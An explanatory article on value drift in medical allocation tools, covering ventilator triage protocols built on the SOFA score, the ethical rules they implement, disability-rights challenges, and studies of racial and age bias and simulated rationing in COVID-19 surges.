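# Value drift in AI tools that allocate scarce medical resources

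## What allocation tools do and what it means for one to drift from a rule

Triage means deciding which patients get a treatment first, or get it at all, when there isn't enough for everyone. Transplant services always have to do it, because there are never enough donor organs for everyone on the waiting list. Intensive care units do it too, even outside pandemics. Wilkinson (2020) notes in *Frailty Triage* that many adult units run close to capacity and turn away some patients as too well to benefit and others as too ill. In early 2020, as COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy, several countries hurried to write down who should get intensive care if beds and ventilators ran out.

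Hospitals and transplant systems try to decide how to allocate scarce resources before patients arrive. An institution's *adopted rule* is the allocation rule it has formally approved, together with its stated reasons. A doctor cannot determine which of two patients gets a bed from a rule such as "save as many people as possible" alone, so staff use a tool such as a score sheet, a statistical model or, more recently, a chat assistant. Any tool that ranks patients follows some rule, called its *distributive default*, whether or not anyone chose that rule. *Value drift* occurs when a deployed tool's distributive default differs from the adopted rule, either from its first day in use or because of a later change.

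People drifted from allocation rules before computers were involved. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) describes organ waiting lists in the United States that were officially first come, first served, while gatekeepers kept ill or old people off them. Expected outcome had become an unannounced part of the rule. A tool can make the same kind of substitution for every patient it ranks, even if nobody intends it.

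### Three kinds of tool

A point score adds up points for facts about a patient. Anyone can work one out on paper, and a careful reader can see what it favours. One draft for British hospitals in March 2020, which Wilkinson reproduces, gave 0 to 6 points for age, 1 to 9 for frailty and further points for other illnesses, then subtracted one point for women. Patients with more than 8 points would not get invasive ventilation. A 72-year-old man with a frailty score of 5 and no other illness would have been ineligible with 9 points, while a woman of the same age and health would have stayed eligible with 8. Health officials reportedly rejected the draft. The most important point score in crisis standards of care, the rules for hospitals when demand exceeds what they can provide, is the SOFA score, which grades organ dysfunction from 0 to 24.

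A statistical prediction model is a formula that a computer fits to the records of past patients. It turns a new patient's details into a probability, such as the chance of being alive in six months. Somebody must then choose a cut-off before the probability can be used to allocate treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) write this step as a rule to treat the patient if f(x) > λ, where f(x) is the predicted probability for a patient with features x and λ is the cut-off.

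The same forecast can serve opposite rules, so somebody also has to decide whether to give priority to the patients with the worst predicted outcomes or the best. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with the worst predicted outcomes, those at high risk of a heart attack. But when a treatment is burdensome or scarce, as ventilators can be in a pandemic, van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors may reserve it for people with the best predicted outcomes.

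A language model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, is an AI system trained on text that answers in text. A hospital can describe two patients to it in ordinary sentences and ask which should get the bed. The model has no list of points to read and no λ that anyone set, so the only way to learn its distributive default is to give it many cases and study the answers. AI models are already in medical use for triage decisions, according to *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025). *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single model deployed unchecked would apply its particular values to patients at scale. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that language models rarely choose a coin toss between two kidney patients when offered the option.

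### The rules a tool can follow

Persad and colleagues sort the candidate rules into eight principles under four headings. A lottery and first come, first served are ways of treating people equally. Taking the sickest first, or the youngest first, favours the worst off. Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years both maximize benefit. The last heading, social usefulness, covers priority for people whose work will save others, such as vaccine makers in an epidemic, and priority as a reward for past sacrifice. Their proposal combines several principles, because they think none is enough alone.

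They also reject the popular idea that medicine alone can settle how to allocate scarce resources: "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." A prognosis is a fact about a patient, but choosing to act on it rather than on age or waiting time is a decision about what matters. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about triage, where every decision reflects some set of values, explicit or implicit, and there is no single gold standard to check it against.

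To state the differences exactly, let *p* be a patient's chance of surviving with the scarce treatment, *q* the chance of surviving without it, and *L* the number of years the patient can expect to live after surviving.

**Saving the most lives** means maximizing the expected number of survivors, which is the sum of *q* over all the patients plus the sum of *p − q* over the patients who get the treatment. The first sum is the same whoever gets treated, so the rule is to treat the patients with the largest *p − q*. ICU Management & Practice (2005) defined benefit in triage the same way, as the predicted increase in the probability of survival from intensive care, and observed that some survivors would have lived without it. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, call this the treatment effect and write it in statistical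 notation as Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with treatment minus the outcome without it.

**Maximizing life-years** multiplies the gain by the years at stake and gives priority to the patients with the largest *L × (p − q)*. Persad and colleagues show that this rule can favour different patients than counting lives does. Suppose a hospital can save either one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live another 10 years each. Maximizing life-years favours the 20-year-old, by 60 years to 30, while counting lives favours the three 70-year-olds. Persad and colleagues say the right answer is unclear and want the rule to consider both lives and life-years.

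**Priority to the worst off** has a standard philosophical statement in Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997): "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Parfit means badly off in absolute terms, and compares it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Ehlert's *Double Threshold Prioritarianism* (2025) gives a formula for the weighted form of this view in health care. The rule is to choose the outcome with the highest sum of f(*w*), where *w* is each person's well-being and f is a function that always rises, but ever more slowly. One suggestion for f is the square root. Raising someone from 1 to 4 then adds 1 to the sum, while the same three-unit gain from 9 to 12 adds only 0.46.

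The strict form of the priority view skips this weighing and treats the worst off first, however little the treatment helps them. Parfit rejected this, holding that large enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh small benefits to worse-off people. Wilkinson (2026), in *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability*, gives the usual reason for siding with Parfit, which is that a strict rule could spend an entire gene-therapy budget on infants with the gravest form of spinal muscular atrophy even if the therapy hardly helped them. The article also distinguishes giving priority to the worse off from claiming that they benefit most, and this distinction will matter for allocation tools. The worse off sometimes do benefit most, but the priority view holds even when they don't.

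People also disagree about who counts as worst off. If it is the person with the poorest prospects from now on, the rule becomes sickest first, or lowest *q* first, but if it is the person who will have had the least life in total, the rule favours the young. Persad and colleagues take the whole-life reading. They call sickest-first allocation inherently flawed when scarcity is lasting, because how ill someone is today is arbitrary, and the patient who is healthier now may be just as ill next year, with no organ left. Herlitz (2018), in *Health, priority to the worse off, and time*, argues that the whole-life reading is implausible as the only standard in health care and that prospects from now on count as well. An institution that adopts "priority to the worst off" without saying which reading it means leaves that choice to the tool's designer.

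**Equal chances by lottery** gives each of *n* patients a chance of *k/n* at one of *k* treatments. Parfit mentions that fairness may require a lottery when a good cannot be divided. Lotteries are quick and hard to corrupt, and they need almost no information about the patients. Persad and colleagues object that a lottery ignores whether a patient stands to gain 40 years or 4 months, and would use one only to choose between roughly equal candidates. A few philosophers would use lotteries more widely. Wilkinson's *Frailty Triage* cites John Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide whether a lifeboat goes to five people or to one.

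### Four patients and two ventilators

An invented case shows how these rules can lead to different choices. Four patients need a ventilator, and the hospital has two. Each ventilator stays with one patient throughout, and using one does not change how many years a survivor has left to live.

| Patient | Survival with ventilator (*p*) | Survival without (*q*) | Years left if they survive (*L*) | Gain in survival (*p − q*) | Life-years gained |
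|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.40 | 20.0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 12 | 0.60 | 7.2 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.23 | 4.6 |

Four ways of ranking these people produce four different pairs.

| Ranking | Who gets a ventilator | Expected survivors | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest survival on the ventilator | B and C | 1.82 | 36.2 |
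| Largest gain in survival | A and B | 1.92 | 48.7 |
| Most life-years gained | A and C | 1.62 | 49.0 |
| Lowest survival without the ventilator | A and D | 1.55 | 46.1 |
| Lottery | Any two | 1.69 | 41.2 |

Giving the ventilators to A and B is expected to save more lives than giving them to B and C. The expected number of survivors is 1.92 with A and B (0.50 + 0.90 for the two on ventilators, plus 0.50 + 0.02 for the two without) and 1.82 with B and C (0.90 + 0.80, plus 0.10 + 0.02). B and C have by far the best chances on a ventilator, but C has an even chance of surviving without one. A ventilator therefore raises C's chance of survival by only 0.30, compared with 0.40 for A.

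So ranking by survival chance is not the same as saving the most lives, although the two often pass for one. According to *Frailty Triage*, 25 of 26 ventilator policies in the United States endorsed preference for the patients most likely to survive, and Wilkinson's comment is that such a principle saves more lives. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, likewise say that putting first the patients with the highest chance of survival and the shortest expected treatment would maximize the number saved. (Length of treatment is a real consideration, because a ventilator that comes free early can save somebody else. The four-patient case leaves it out.)

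The shortcut works when *q* is the same for every patient. For example, if nobody can survive without a ventilator, *q* is zero for all and *p − q* is simply *p*. It fails when some candidates would have a decent chance on ordinary care, as C does. An Israeli national commission worded its principle to avoid this problem. Steinberg, Levy-Lahad and colleagues report in *Israeli Position Paper* (2020) that patients who would die without treatment and have good chances with it take precedence both over those who can survive without it and over those whose prospects are slim even with it. Applied to the table, this principle sets aside C and D and leaves A and B, the pair with the most expected survivors.

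In the life-years column, choosing A and C over A and B gains only 0.3 of a life-year in total and loses 0.30 of an expected survivor. A hospital that had adopted the life-years ranking might well want to know that before the tool made the trade. The lottery yields more expected survivors than either the life-years ranking or the strict sickest-first ranking.

Priority to the worst off gives no fixed answer here until somebody chooses the weights. If a patient's chance of survival measures how well off they are, and the tool applies the square root, the weighted gains are 0.39 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.19 for C and 0.36 for D. A and B then get the ventilators, and this pair also saves the most lives. D replaces B if the tool uses a logarithm, which favours the worst off more steeply, or if it keeps the square root but measures expected years of life instead of chance of survival. A designer could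 make either change in one line of code and still truthfully describe the tool as giving priority to the worst off. The whole-life version requires each patient's age, which is not in the table, and a tool without that input could not apply it.

The numbers in the table are exact by assumption. A model that predicted *p* perfectly would still rank B and C highest. In a hospital whose adopted rule was to save the most lives, that ranking would reduce the expected number of survivors by 0.10 per round, or about one extra death every ten such rounds. Checking the model's predictions against outcomes would not reveal the problem, because the predictions would be correct.

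van Amsterdam and colleagues describe how this can happen with a treatment other than ventilation. A cancer centre wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects, and decides to keep it for the patients who will live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. The model is good: fast-growing tumours do kill sooner. Yet fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the people who gain little and withholds treatment from the people it would have helped. Those patients die sooner than before, which fits the model's forecast, and its measured ability to tell long survivors from short ones stays good or even improves. The cancer centre is hypothetical, though the medical assumptions are realistic, and the paper backs the case with a proof and simulations. These establish that an accurate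 model can lead to harmful allocation under ordinary-looking conditions. They do not measure how often hospitals have done this.

People build tools around *p* or *q* when the rule calls for the difference mostly because the difference is hard to estimate. No patient both receives the ventilator and goes without it, so no patient's record contains *p − q*. Sharma and Wilder explain that estimating it takes a randomized trial or strong assumptions about why some past patients were treated and others were not, whereas ordinary administrative records are enough to predict how people fare without help. They call ranking people by that prediction risk-based targeting. In data from five trials, on subjects as different as job training and acupuncture, people at higher risk tended to benefit more in most of the trials, but risk did not explain much of the variation in benefit.

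Ranking by risk can also be deliberate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a programme for unemployed workers in which the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Serving the people with the longest predicted spells was a poor way to get the most from the budget, but a reasonable way to reach the worst off, if being worst off means being unemployed for a long time. Similarly, in the ventilator example, a tool that ranks by lowest *q* and selects A and D has drifted badly if the hospital adopted saving the most lives, but has not drifted at all if it adopted sickest first. Finding value drift therefore requires knowing which rule was adopted as well as examining the tool.

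### Drift at deployment, drift over time, and ordinary error

The radiotherapy model was wrong for its purpose on the day it went into use. This is value drift in one of its two senses, where a gap between the distributive default and the adopted rule is present from the start. "Drift" is a slightly awkward word for this, since the tool hasn't changed since it went into use. The gap arose because the rule changed at some point between the committee approving it and other people turning it into a prediction, a weight or a prompt.

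In the other sense, the tool matches the adopted rule at first and stops matching it later. Suppose the four patients arrive at a hospital where, with the care then available, nobody survives without a ventilator. All the values of *q* are zero, so ranking by *p* picks B and C, which is what saving the most lives requires. A year later the staff have learned to support patients with oxygen masks, and the values of *q* rise to those in the table. The tool still picks B and C, so it no longer follows the adopted rule, even though its forecasts of survival on the ventilator are as accurate as before and no one has changed the code. Drift can also happen because the tool changes, as when a supplier replaces a language model with a newer version.

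Both of these differ from ordinary prediction error, in which a tool ranks by the right quantity but estimates it badly. Suppose the hospital's tool correctly ranks by *p − q* but puts B's chance of surviving without a ventilator at 0.65 when it is really 0.30. B's estimated gain falls to 0.25, C moves ahead, and the ventilators go to A and C. Expected survivors fall to 1.62, which is worse than the 1.82 from the tool that ranked by the wrong quantity, so value drift is not always the more harmful failure. Better data would fix the estimate of *q*, but for a tool that ranks by *p*, it would only make the estimates for B and C more certain without changing what the tool ranks by.

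One way to tell error from value drift is to imagine that the tool perfectly predicts whatever it predicts. If its ranking would then agree with the adopted rule, the problem was error, and if it would still disagree, the problem is value drift. In practice, looking at who got treated is not enough to tell which it is. The tool with the bad estimate of *q* chose A and C, the same pair that a tool maximizing life-years would have chosen, so an observer could not tell from that one decision whether the hospital had a poor estimate or a different rule.

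Some hospitals have not adopted a rule to compare a tool's behavior with. Persad and colleagues complain that many allocation systems never make their content explicit or justify how they balance one principle against another. Without an adopted rule, a tool cannot drift in either sense. Its default way of distributing resources becomes the hospital's policy without anyone having approved it, which may be worse than drift.

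Error is also hard to distinguish from drift when it falls on one group and perpetuates itself. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A model advises against ECMO for anyone with a predicted survival below 10 per cent, which includes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. The machines then improve, and these patients might now do well on them, but no one finds out because they never receive the treatment and so never add a survivor to the data. By the test of perfect predictions this is an error, since a correct forecast would put them above the threshold. In practice, however, it excludes stem-cell transplant patients indefinitely, under a rule no committee approved. Because a distributive default is the rule a tool follows *in effect*, an error this persistent should be grouped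 with value drift over time.

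## Pandemic rules for ventilators and the severity score used to apply them

Several American states had plans for a ventilator shortage before COVID-19, and many more wrote them in the spring of 2020. These plans form the core of crisis standards of care in the United States. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports that all of them told hospitals to stop treating people in order of arrival when intensive care was overwhelmed, and to give beds and ventilators to the patients most likely to survive. Most states used the SOFA score to identify these patients.

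American ventilator protocols generally stayed inactive throughout the pandemic, according to Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021), in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, mention a single case of ventilator rationing in the city's first wave. Nearly everything known about how the protocols would have worked therefore comes from researchers who applied them on paper to patients who did get treatment. One advantage of this method is that everyone got a ventilator, so the records show who survived with one, including the people a protocol would have refused.

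### From exclusion criteria to reassessment

New York's guideline, which a state task force finished in 2015, has three steps. Walsh and colleagues turned its text into computer code. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) did the same in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*.

The first step is to check patients against a short list of exclusion criteria, meant for those who will die almost immediately even with treatment. The list includes some kinds of cardiac arrest, low blood pressure that no treatment reverses, severe burns, and brain injury with no movement in response to pain. Wunsch and colleagues applied the list to 40,439 past admissions of ventilated patients, and 5.4 per cent met at least one criterion, usually cardiac arrest.

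In the second step, staff calculate a SOFA score for everyone else and convert it to a colour. Red patients come first and yellow patients second, while blue patients get a ventilator only if any are left over. When there are too few ventilators for everyone of one colour, recipients are chosen at random from that group.

The third step is reassessment, in which staff recalculate the score of each patient on a ventilator after 48 hours and again after 120 hours. A patient who is getting worse, or not improving fast enough, can drop to blue and lose the ventilator to a new arrival.

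Other states cut the same scale in different places. Miller and colleagues compared three systems that many hospitals and states copied.

| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SOFA 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | (none) | 15 or more |

A patient with a score of 7 comes first in New York and second in Pennsylvania, although the New York text doesn't assign a colour to a score of exactly 7. Wunsch and colleagues and Walsh and colleagues both put these patients in the top group. Walsh and colleagues also found and filled two gaps in the rules for reassessment. These choices were sensible, but they affect who gets a ventilator, and in a real shortage a programmer might have made them overnight.

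The Pennsylvania bands come from a framework that the physicians Douglas White and Bernard Lo published in March 2020. It has no exclusion list, and it adds points for underlying illness to points for the SOFA score. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that Massachusetts adopted. A SOFA score below 6 earned 1 point, 6 to 9 earned 2, 10 to 12 earned 3, and anything higher earned 4. Underlying illness then added 0, 2 or 4 points. Patients with a total of 1 or 2 came first, those with 3 to 5 next, and those with 6 to 8 last.

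With only eight possible totals, many patients will tie. The model hospital policy that White's group wrote in Pittsburgh broke ties in favour of people at an earlier stage of life, and then by lottery. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) describes the Yale–New Haven hospitals' protocol, which left age out but gave priority to some pregnant patients and to health workers with repeated patient contact. A team of at least one doctor and one nurse who were not treating the patients made the decisions.

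### The arguments over the rule

Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues made the best-known case for saving the most lives in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020). They put maximizing benefit first and accept that this can mean taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Length of life after recovery is a secondary aim, because doctors working under pressure know little about it. They would choose at random among patients with a similar prognosis. Saving the most lives is attractive partly because nobody has to judge how good or useful a patient's life is. It also gives the best chance of living to someone who doesn't yet know whether they will fall ill, or how badly.

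White and Lo thought that survival to hospital discharge was an inadequate measure by itself, because it gives a patient who will die of cancer within months the same priority as one who could live for decades. Their point system combines survival to discharge with longer-term survival, so neither decides a patient's priority alone. They also opposed exclusion lists, because excluding a whole category of patients suggests that their lives are not worth saving, and may deny them ventilators even when there are enough. In their framework everyone stays eligible, and the cut-off changes with the supply of ventilators.

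A lottery is easier to justify when a score predicts survival poorly, because drawing lots then causes few extra deaths and avoids whatever biases the score has. Riviello and colleagues estimated the difference in deaths using data from 244 patients who had been on ventilators in six Boston-area hospitals. In a severe shortage of 140 ventilators, they estimated 76 extra deaths under the Massachusetts score and 88 under a lottery, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.06). In a shortage of 30, the estimates were 8 and 23. No racial group clearly did better under the lottery. So in these hospitals a lottery would have led to more deaths, especially in a mild shortage, when a score is needed only to identify the few patients with the worst prospects.

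Reserve systems are meant to keep a survival ranking while protecting groups it tends to rank low. The hospital divides its ventilators into categories, for example some open to everyone and some held for patients from deprived districts, and ranks patients separately within each. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez worked out the theory in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*. They argue that a single points system forces every value onto one scale, while a reserve lets a community state openly how much it wants to set aside for each.

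They also proved that the order in which staff fill the categories matters. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators and reserves three for patients from deprived districts. Twenty patients need one, and those from deprived districts rank 2nd, 5th, 9th, 12th, 14th and 17th for survival. If staff fill the reserved places first, these go to patients 2, 5 and 9, and the seven open places go to the highest-ranked remaining patients. The ten people treated are the top ten, the same as with no reserve. If staff fill the open places first, patients 2 and 5 get ventilators through their ranking, and the reserved places go to patients 9, 12 and 14. Five patients from deprived districts then get ventilators instead of three. Even if a hospital adopted the reserve after public consultation, the order in which a program fills the places could determine whether the reserve has any effect.

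Disability organisations objected mainly to exclusion lists and to counting long-term survival. An exclusion list turns people away because of a diagnosis, although many people with that diagnosis might survive. Some disabled people do have shorter lives, in part because they have had worse medical care, and a rule that counts future years disadvantages them again. But a rule that ignores everything after discharge can give the last ventilator to someone with weeks to live, as in White and Lo's example of the cancer patient. Still, many disabilities hardly change a person's chance of surviving an acute illness, so a rule that counts only short-term survival meets much of the objection while still aiming to save lives.

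### Complaints, revisions and a German statute

In late March 2020 disability groups filed complaints against Washington, Alabama, Tennessee and other states with the Office for Civil Rights, the branch of the US Department of Health and Human Services that enforces anti-discrimination law in health care. On 28 March the office warned hospitals that the law still applied in an emergency and that they could not ration care based on stereotypes or judgements about a disabled person's quality of life. In April Alabama gave up a 2010 plan that had named severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator, and Pennsylvania dropped its list of conditions that counted against a patient. Utah went further in August, removing long-term life expectancy from its criteria and telling hospitals to adjust the organ-failure score where an existing disability would inflate it.

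White and Lo revised their framework on 22 April 2020, after critics argued that it broke anti-discrimination law. The revision removed diagnoses from the rule, but Wunsch and colleagues found the new version hard to apply to individual patients. They note that guidelines based on it, such as Colorado's, made it workable by putting specific diagnoses back into the tool used to apply it.

In May 2024 the department issued a broader regulation under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which covers hospitals that receive federal money. These hospitals may not deny or limit treatment because of bias about disability or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. They also may not use any measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability.

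Germany dealt with the question by statute. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had failed in its duty to protect disabled people from disadvantage in triage. Parliament responded a year later with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. It allowed doctors in a pandemic shortage to choose between patients only by their current and short-term probability of survival, and barred them from withdrawing intensive care from one patient to treat another. A group of intensive-care and emergency doctors challenged the law. In a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published that November, the court declared the triage rules void. It held that they interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to make them, which leaves legislation to the sixteen states. The court did not settle whether short-term survival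 is the right criterion.

### What a SOFA score contains

By the end of these disputes, American protocols agreed on short-term survival as a criterion and usually estimated it with SOFA. According to *The SOFA score*, the score's creators devised it after a consensus meeting in 1994 to describe how organ failure develops over time, not to predict outcome, although they accepted that any such measure would be associated with mortality.

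The score is the sum of grades from 0 to 4 for six organ systems. For the lungs, staff compare the oxygen in the blood with the oxygen the patient is breathing. They count platelets to judge clotting and measure bilirubin to judge the liver. They grade circulation by blood pressure and the drugs needed to keep it up, and the brain by the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside test of eye opening, speech and movement. For the kidneys, they measure creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood.

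A plain sum treats four points for failing lungs as equal to one point for a mild problem in each of four organs, even if the two patients have different chances of survival. The creatinine points are a particular problem because, as Miller and colleagues point out, Black patients have higher average creatinine than White patients with the same kidney function. A single point can raise a patient's score from 5 to 6, which moves the patient out of the first band in Pennsylvania.

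A patient's score also depends on when the readings are taken. When Wunsch and colleagues replaced each patient's first readings in intensive care with the worst readings of the first 24 hours, 60 per cent of the scores changed, and the share of admissions in New York's lowest group rose from 8.9 to 11.3 per cent.

When staff have no reading for an organ, they normally enter zero, the score for a healthy one. Among the patients whom Walsh and colleagues classed as red, the top-priority group, on the day they went onto a ventilator, 30.7 per cent had no reading for at least three of the six organs. These patients had top priority because nobody had tested them, and only 20.0 per cent of them survived, about the same as the 22.5 per cent in the blue group.

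### Equal scores and unequal survival

Researchers judge a score like this by its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients who die above patients who survive. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is whether the predicted number of deaths matches the actual number. A score can discriminate equally well within two groups but be miscalibrated for one if it rates everyone in that group a little too high. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* describes roughly this pattern. SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group, most notably among African American and Hispanic patients,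 with no systematic pattern in discrimination.

Miller and colleagues studied the consequences for triage in 111,885 intensive-care stays by 95,549 Black and White patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The median score was 4 in both groups. In Pennsylvania's top band, 2.7 per cent of Black patients and 3.8 per cent of White patients died. When the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, the odds of death in that band were 35 per cent lower for Black patients. The difference was less clear in other bands. At scores of 9 to 11, the death rate before adjusting for hospital was slightly higher among Black patients (26.2 against 23.8 per cent).

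To estimate how many Black patients the score would wrongly give lower priority, the researchers raised the cut-off for Black patients until mortality among those eligible was the same in both groups, which took two extra points. In a severe shortage under Pennsylvania's bands, this moved 2,601 stays, or 15.6 per cent of Black patients' stays, into the group that would get treatment. The share was 9.0 per cent under New York's bands and 6.5 per cent under Maryland's.

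The 15.6 per cent figure probably overstates how many people were wrongly refused, because the method equalizes group averages, while a hospital trying to save the most lives needs to compare patients just above and below the cutoff. In a rough check using the published counts, about 9 per cent of Black patients with a score of 6 or 7 died, compared with about 11 per cent of White patients with the same scores, so the score did overstate Black patients' risk. But 9 per cent is more than double the death rate among White patients in the top band, so many of the 2,601 were probably not better candidates than the people ahead of them.

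A second large study had similar findings. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) examined 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients, and in a simulation it wrongly kept 9.4 per cent of Black patients out of the top priority group. A more detailed score based on laboratory results was better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived (AUC 0.76 against 0.68), but it erred in the same direction for both groups. Removing creatinine from SOFA reduced the racial error.

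Age is another part of the explanation. SOFA does not include age, and the Black patients in Miller and colleagues' data were almost eight years younger on average. In the Yale–New Haven records, Roy and colleagues found that 19.5 per cent of Black COVID-19 patients scored 6 or more in their first day, against 13.4 per cent of White patients, yet a smaller share of them died (11.0 against 14.5 per cent). After the researchers adjusted for age and other characteristics, the odds of death were about equal. Tolchin and colleagues also found more high scores among Black patients, but they studied the same hospitals over nearly the same months, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

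Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested age directly. They followed 7,660 patients at 22 hospitals in the Midwest, nearly all with COVID-19, who needed ventilation, high-level oxygen or drugs to support blood pressure. In the hospitals they kept aside for testing, SOFA predicted that 13 per cent of patients under 40 would die, and 5 per cent did. For patients over 80 it predicted 14 per cent, and 31 per cent died. The researchers then built a combined score:

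SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

On the combined scale, each decade of age counts for as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 8 scores 11.1, and an 80-year-old with a SOFA score of 5 scores 21.1. New York's colours put the 80-year-old first, although the 30-year-old is much more likely to live. Adding age did less to correct SOFA's overestimate of deaths among Black patients. In the test hospitals, 12.0 per cent of life-support episodes among these patients ended in death, while SOFA alone predicted 13.6 per cent and the combined score 13.4. Miller and colleagues also found a gap that remained after they adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, and nobody has fully explained it.

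Hermsen and colleagues also report that many states had removed age from their protocols on guidance from the Office for Civil Rights. If a state's rule is to save the most lives, a tool that leaves out age, one of the best predictors of death, has drifted from that rule. But if the rule is to save as many lives as possible without disadvantaging anyone for their age, the tool is working as intended, and the state has accepted the additional deaths. People who argue about age in triage rarely distinguish using it to predict death from the separate proposal to favour the young because they have more years ahead.

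In the same test hospitals, SOFA alone had an AUC of 0.54, and New York's three bands had 0.51, barely better than chance. Large studies of general intensive care routinely report about 0.77 for SOFA, mainly because they include many patients in little danger, who are fairly easy to tell apart from the dying. A triage team has to choose among people who all need life support now, so the accuracy a committee reads about before adopting a score may come from a much easier task.

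### Two guidelines and a shortage replayed

Wunsch and colleagues tested whether the New York guideline and the original White and Lo framework, which both rely on SOFA, would lead to the same people being refused ventilators. They applied both to the same 40,439 admissions, from the database that Miller and colleagues later used.

| | New York | White and Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions in the lowest group | 3,612 (8.9%) | 1,738 (4.3%) |
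| Average age in that group | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| Survived to leave hospital | 38.6% | 56.2% |
| Share of all ventilator hours used | 10.5% | 5.0% |

Only 655 admissions were in the lowest group under both rules, and White and Lo's top group included 1,434 that New York ranked lowest. Part of this disagreement is deliberate, because New York's task force considered only survival of the present illness, while White and Lo also counted survival in later years. Both produce a SOFA-based number that looks much the same on a chart, but a hospital choosing between them was choosing between different rules. The survival figures raise doubts about both rules. More than half of the people White and Lo ranked lowest left hospital alive, and refusing all of them would have freed a twentieth of the ventilator time.

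Walsh and colleagues simulated rationing during an actual surge at their New York hospital system, which had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. They assumed that rationing would begin when 250 were in use. It would have begun on 31 March 2020 and lasted 15 days, during which 674 patients were on ventilators. They ran the simulation 10,000 times because the guideline leaves some choices to chance, and they assumed that anyone who lost a ventilator died.

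On average, 164 patients lost out on a ventilator, about a quarter of the total. In reality, 44.4 per cent of them had survived, compared with 34.8 per cent of the newly arrived patients who received a reallocated ventilator. The simulated hospital took ventilators from about 154 patients, of whom 71 would have lived, and gave them to 154 others, of whom 53 survived. The difference in survival rates falls just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06), and the data come from one hospital system. The guideline is meant to save the most lives, but in this simulation it appears to have done worse than leaving patients on their ventilators.

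Almost 95 per cent of the rationing happened when patients were reassessed rather than when they were first assessed, so a ban on withdrawal like the German one would have prevented nearly all of it. Under the guideline, patients become blue if their score is very high, or if after several days on a ventilator their score is moderate or they aren't improving. Selection among blue patients is then random. Nearly half of those who lost ventilators had been on them for a week or more, with a score of 8 to 11 or a lower one that wasn't improving, and 60.6 per cent of this group survived. The typical patient in the study needed 12 days of ventilation, so a patient who hadn't improved by day five or seven was often just slow to recover.

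More accurate SOFA readings would not have solved this, because a random draw among blue patients ignores differences in their scores. By the definitions used here, it is value drift from the start. The researchers tried to fix it by dividing the blue group into three by current score. More patients then lost ventilators, 188 on average, but only 25.3 per cent of them would have survived, so about 47 potential survivors lost ventilators instead of 73. Since the researchers designed and tested the fix on the same patients, it would probably do less well elsewhere. They found no sign that either version worsened racial disparities, although the records did not include race for about a third of the patients.

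### When the score is right and the group still loses

If a perfect predictor replaced SOFA, the errors that Miller, Ashana and their colleagues measured would disappear, because each patient's score would match that patient's real chance of survival. But if members of one group arrive at hospital sicker than everyone else, a perfect predictor would still give more of them low priority. Improving the tool would not remove this disparity, because errors in the tool don't cause it.

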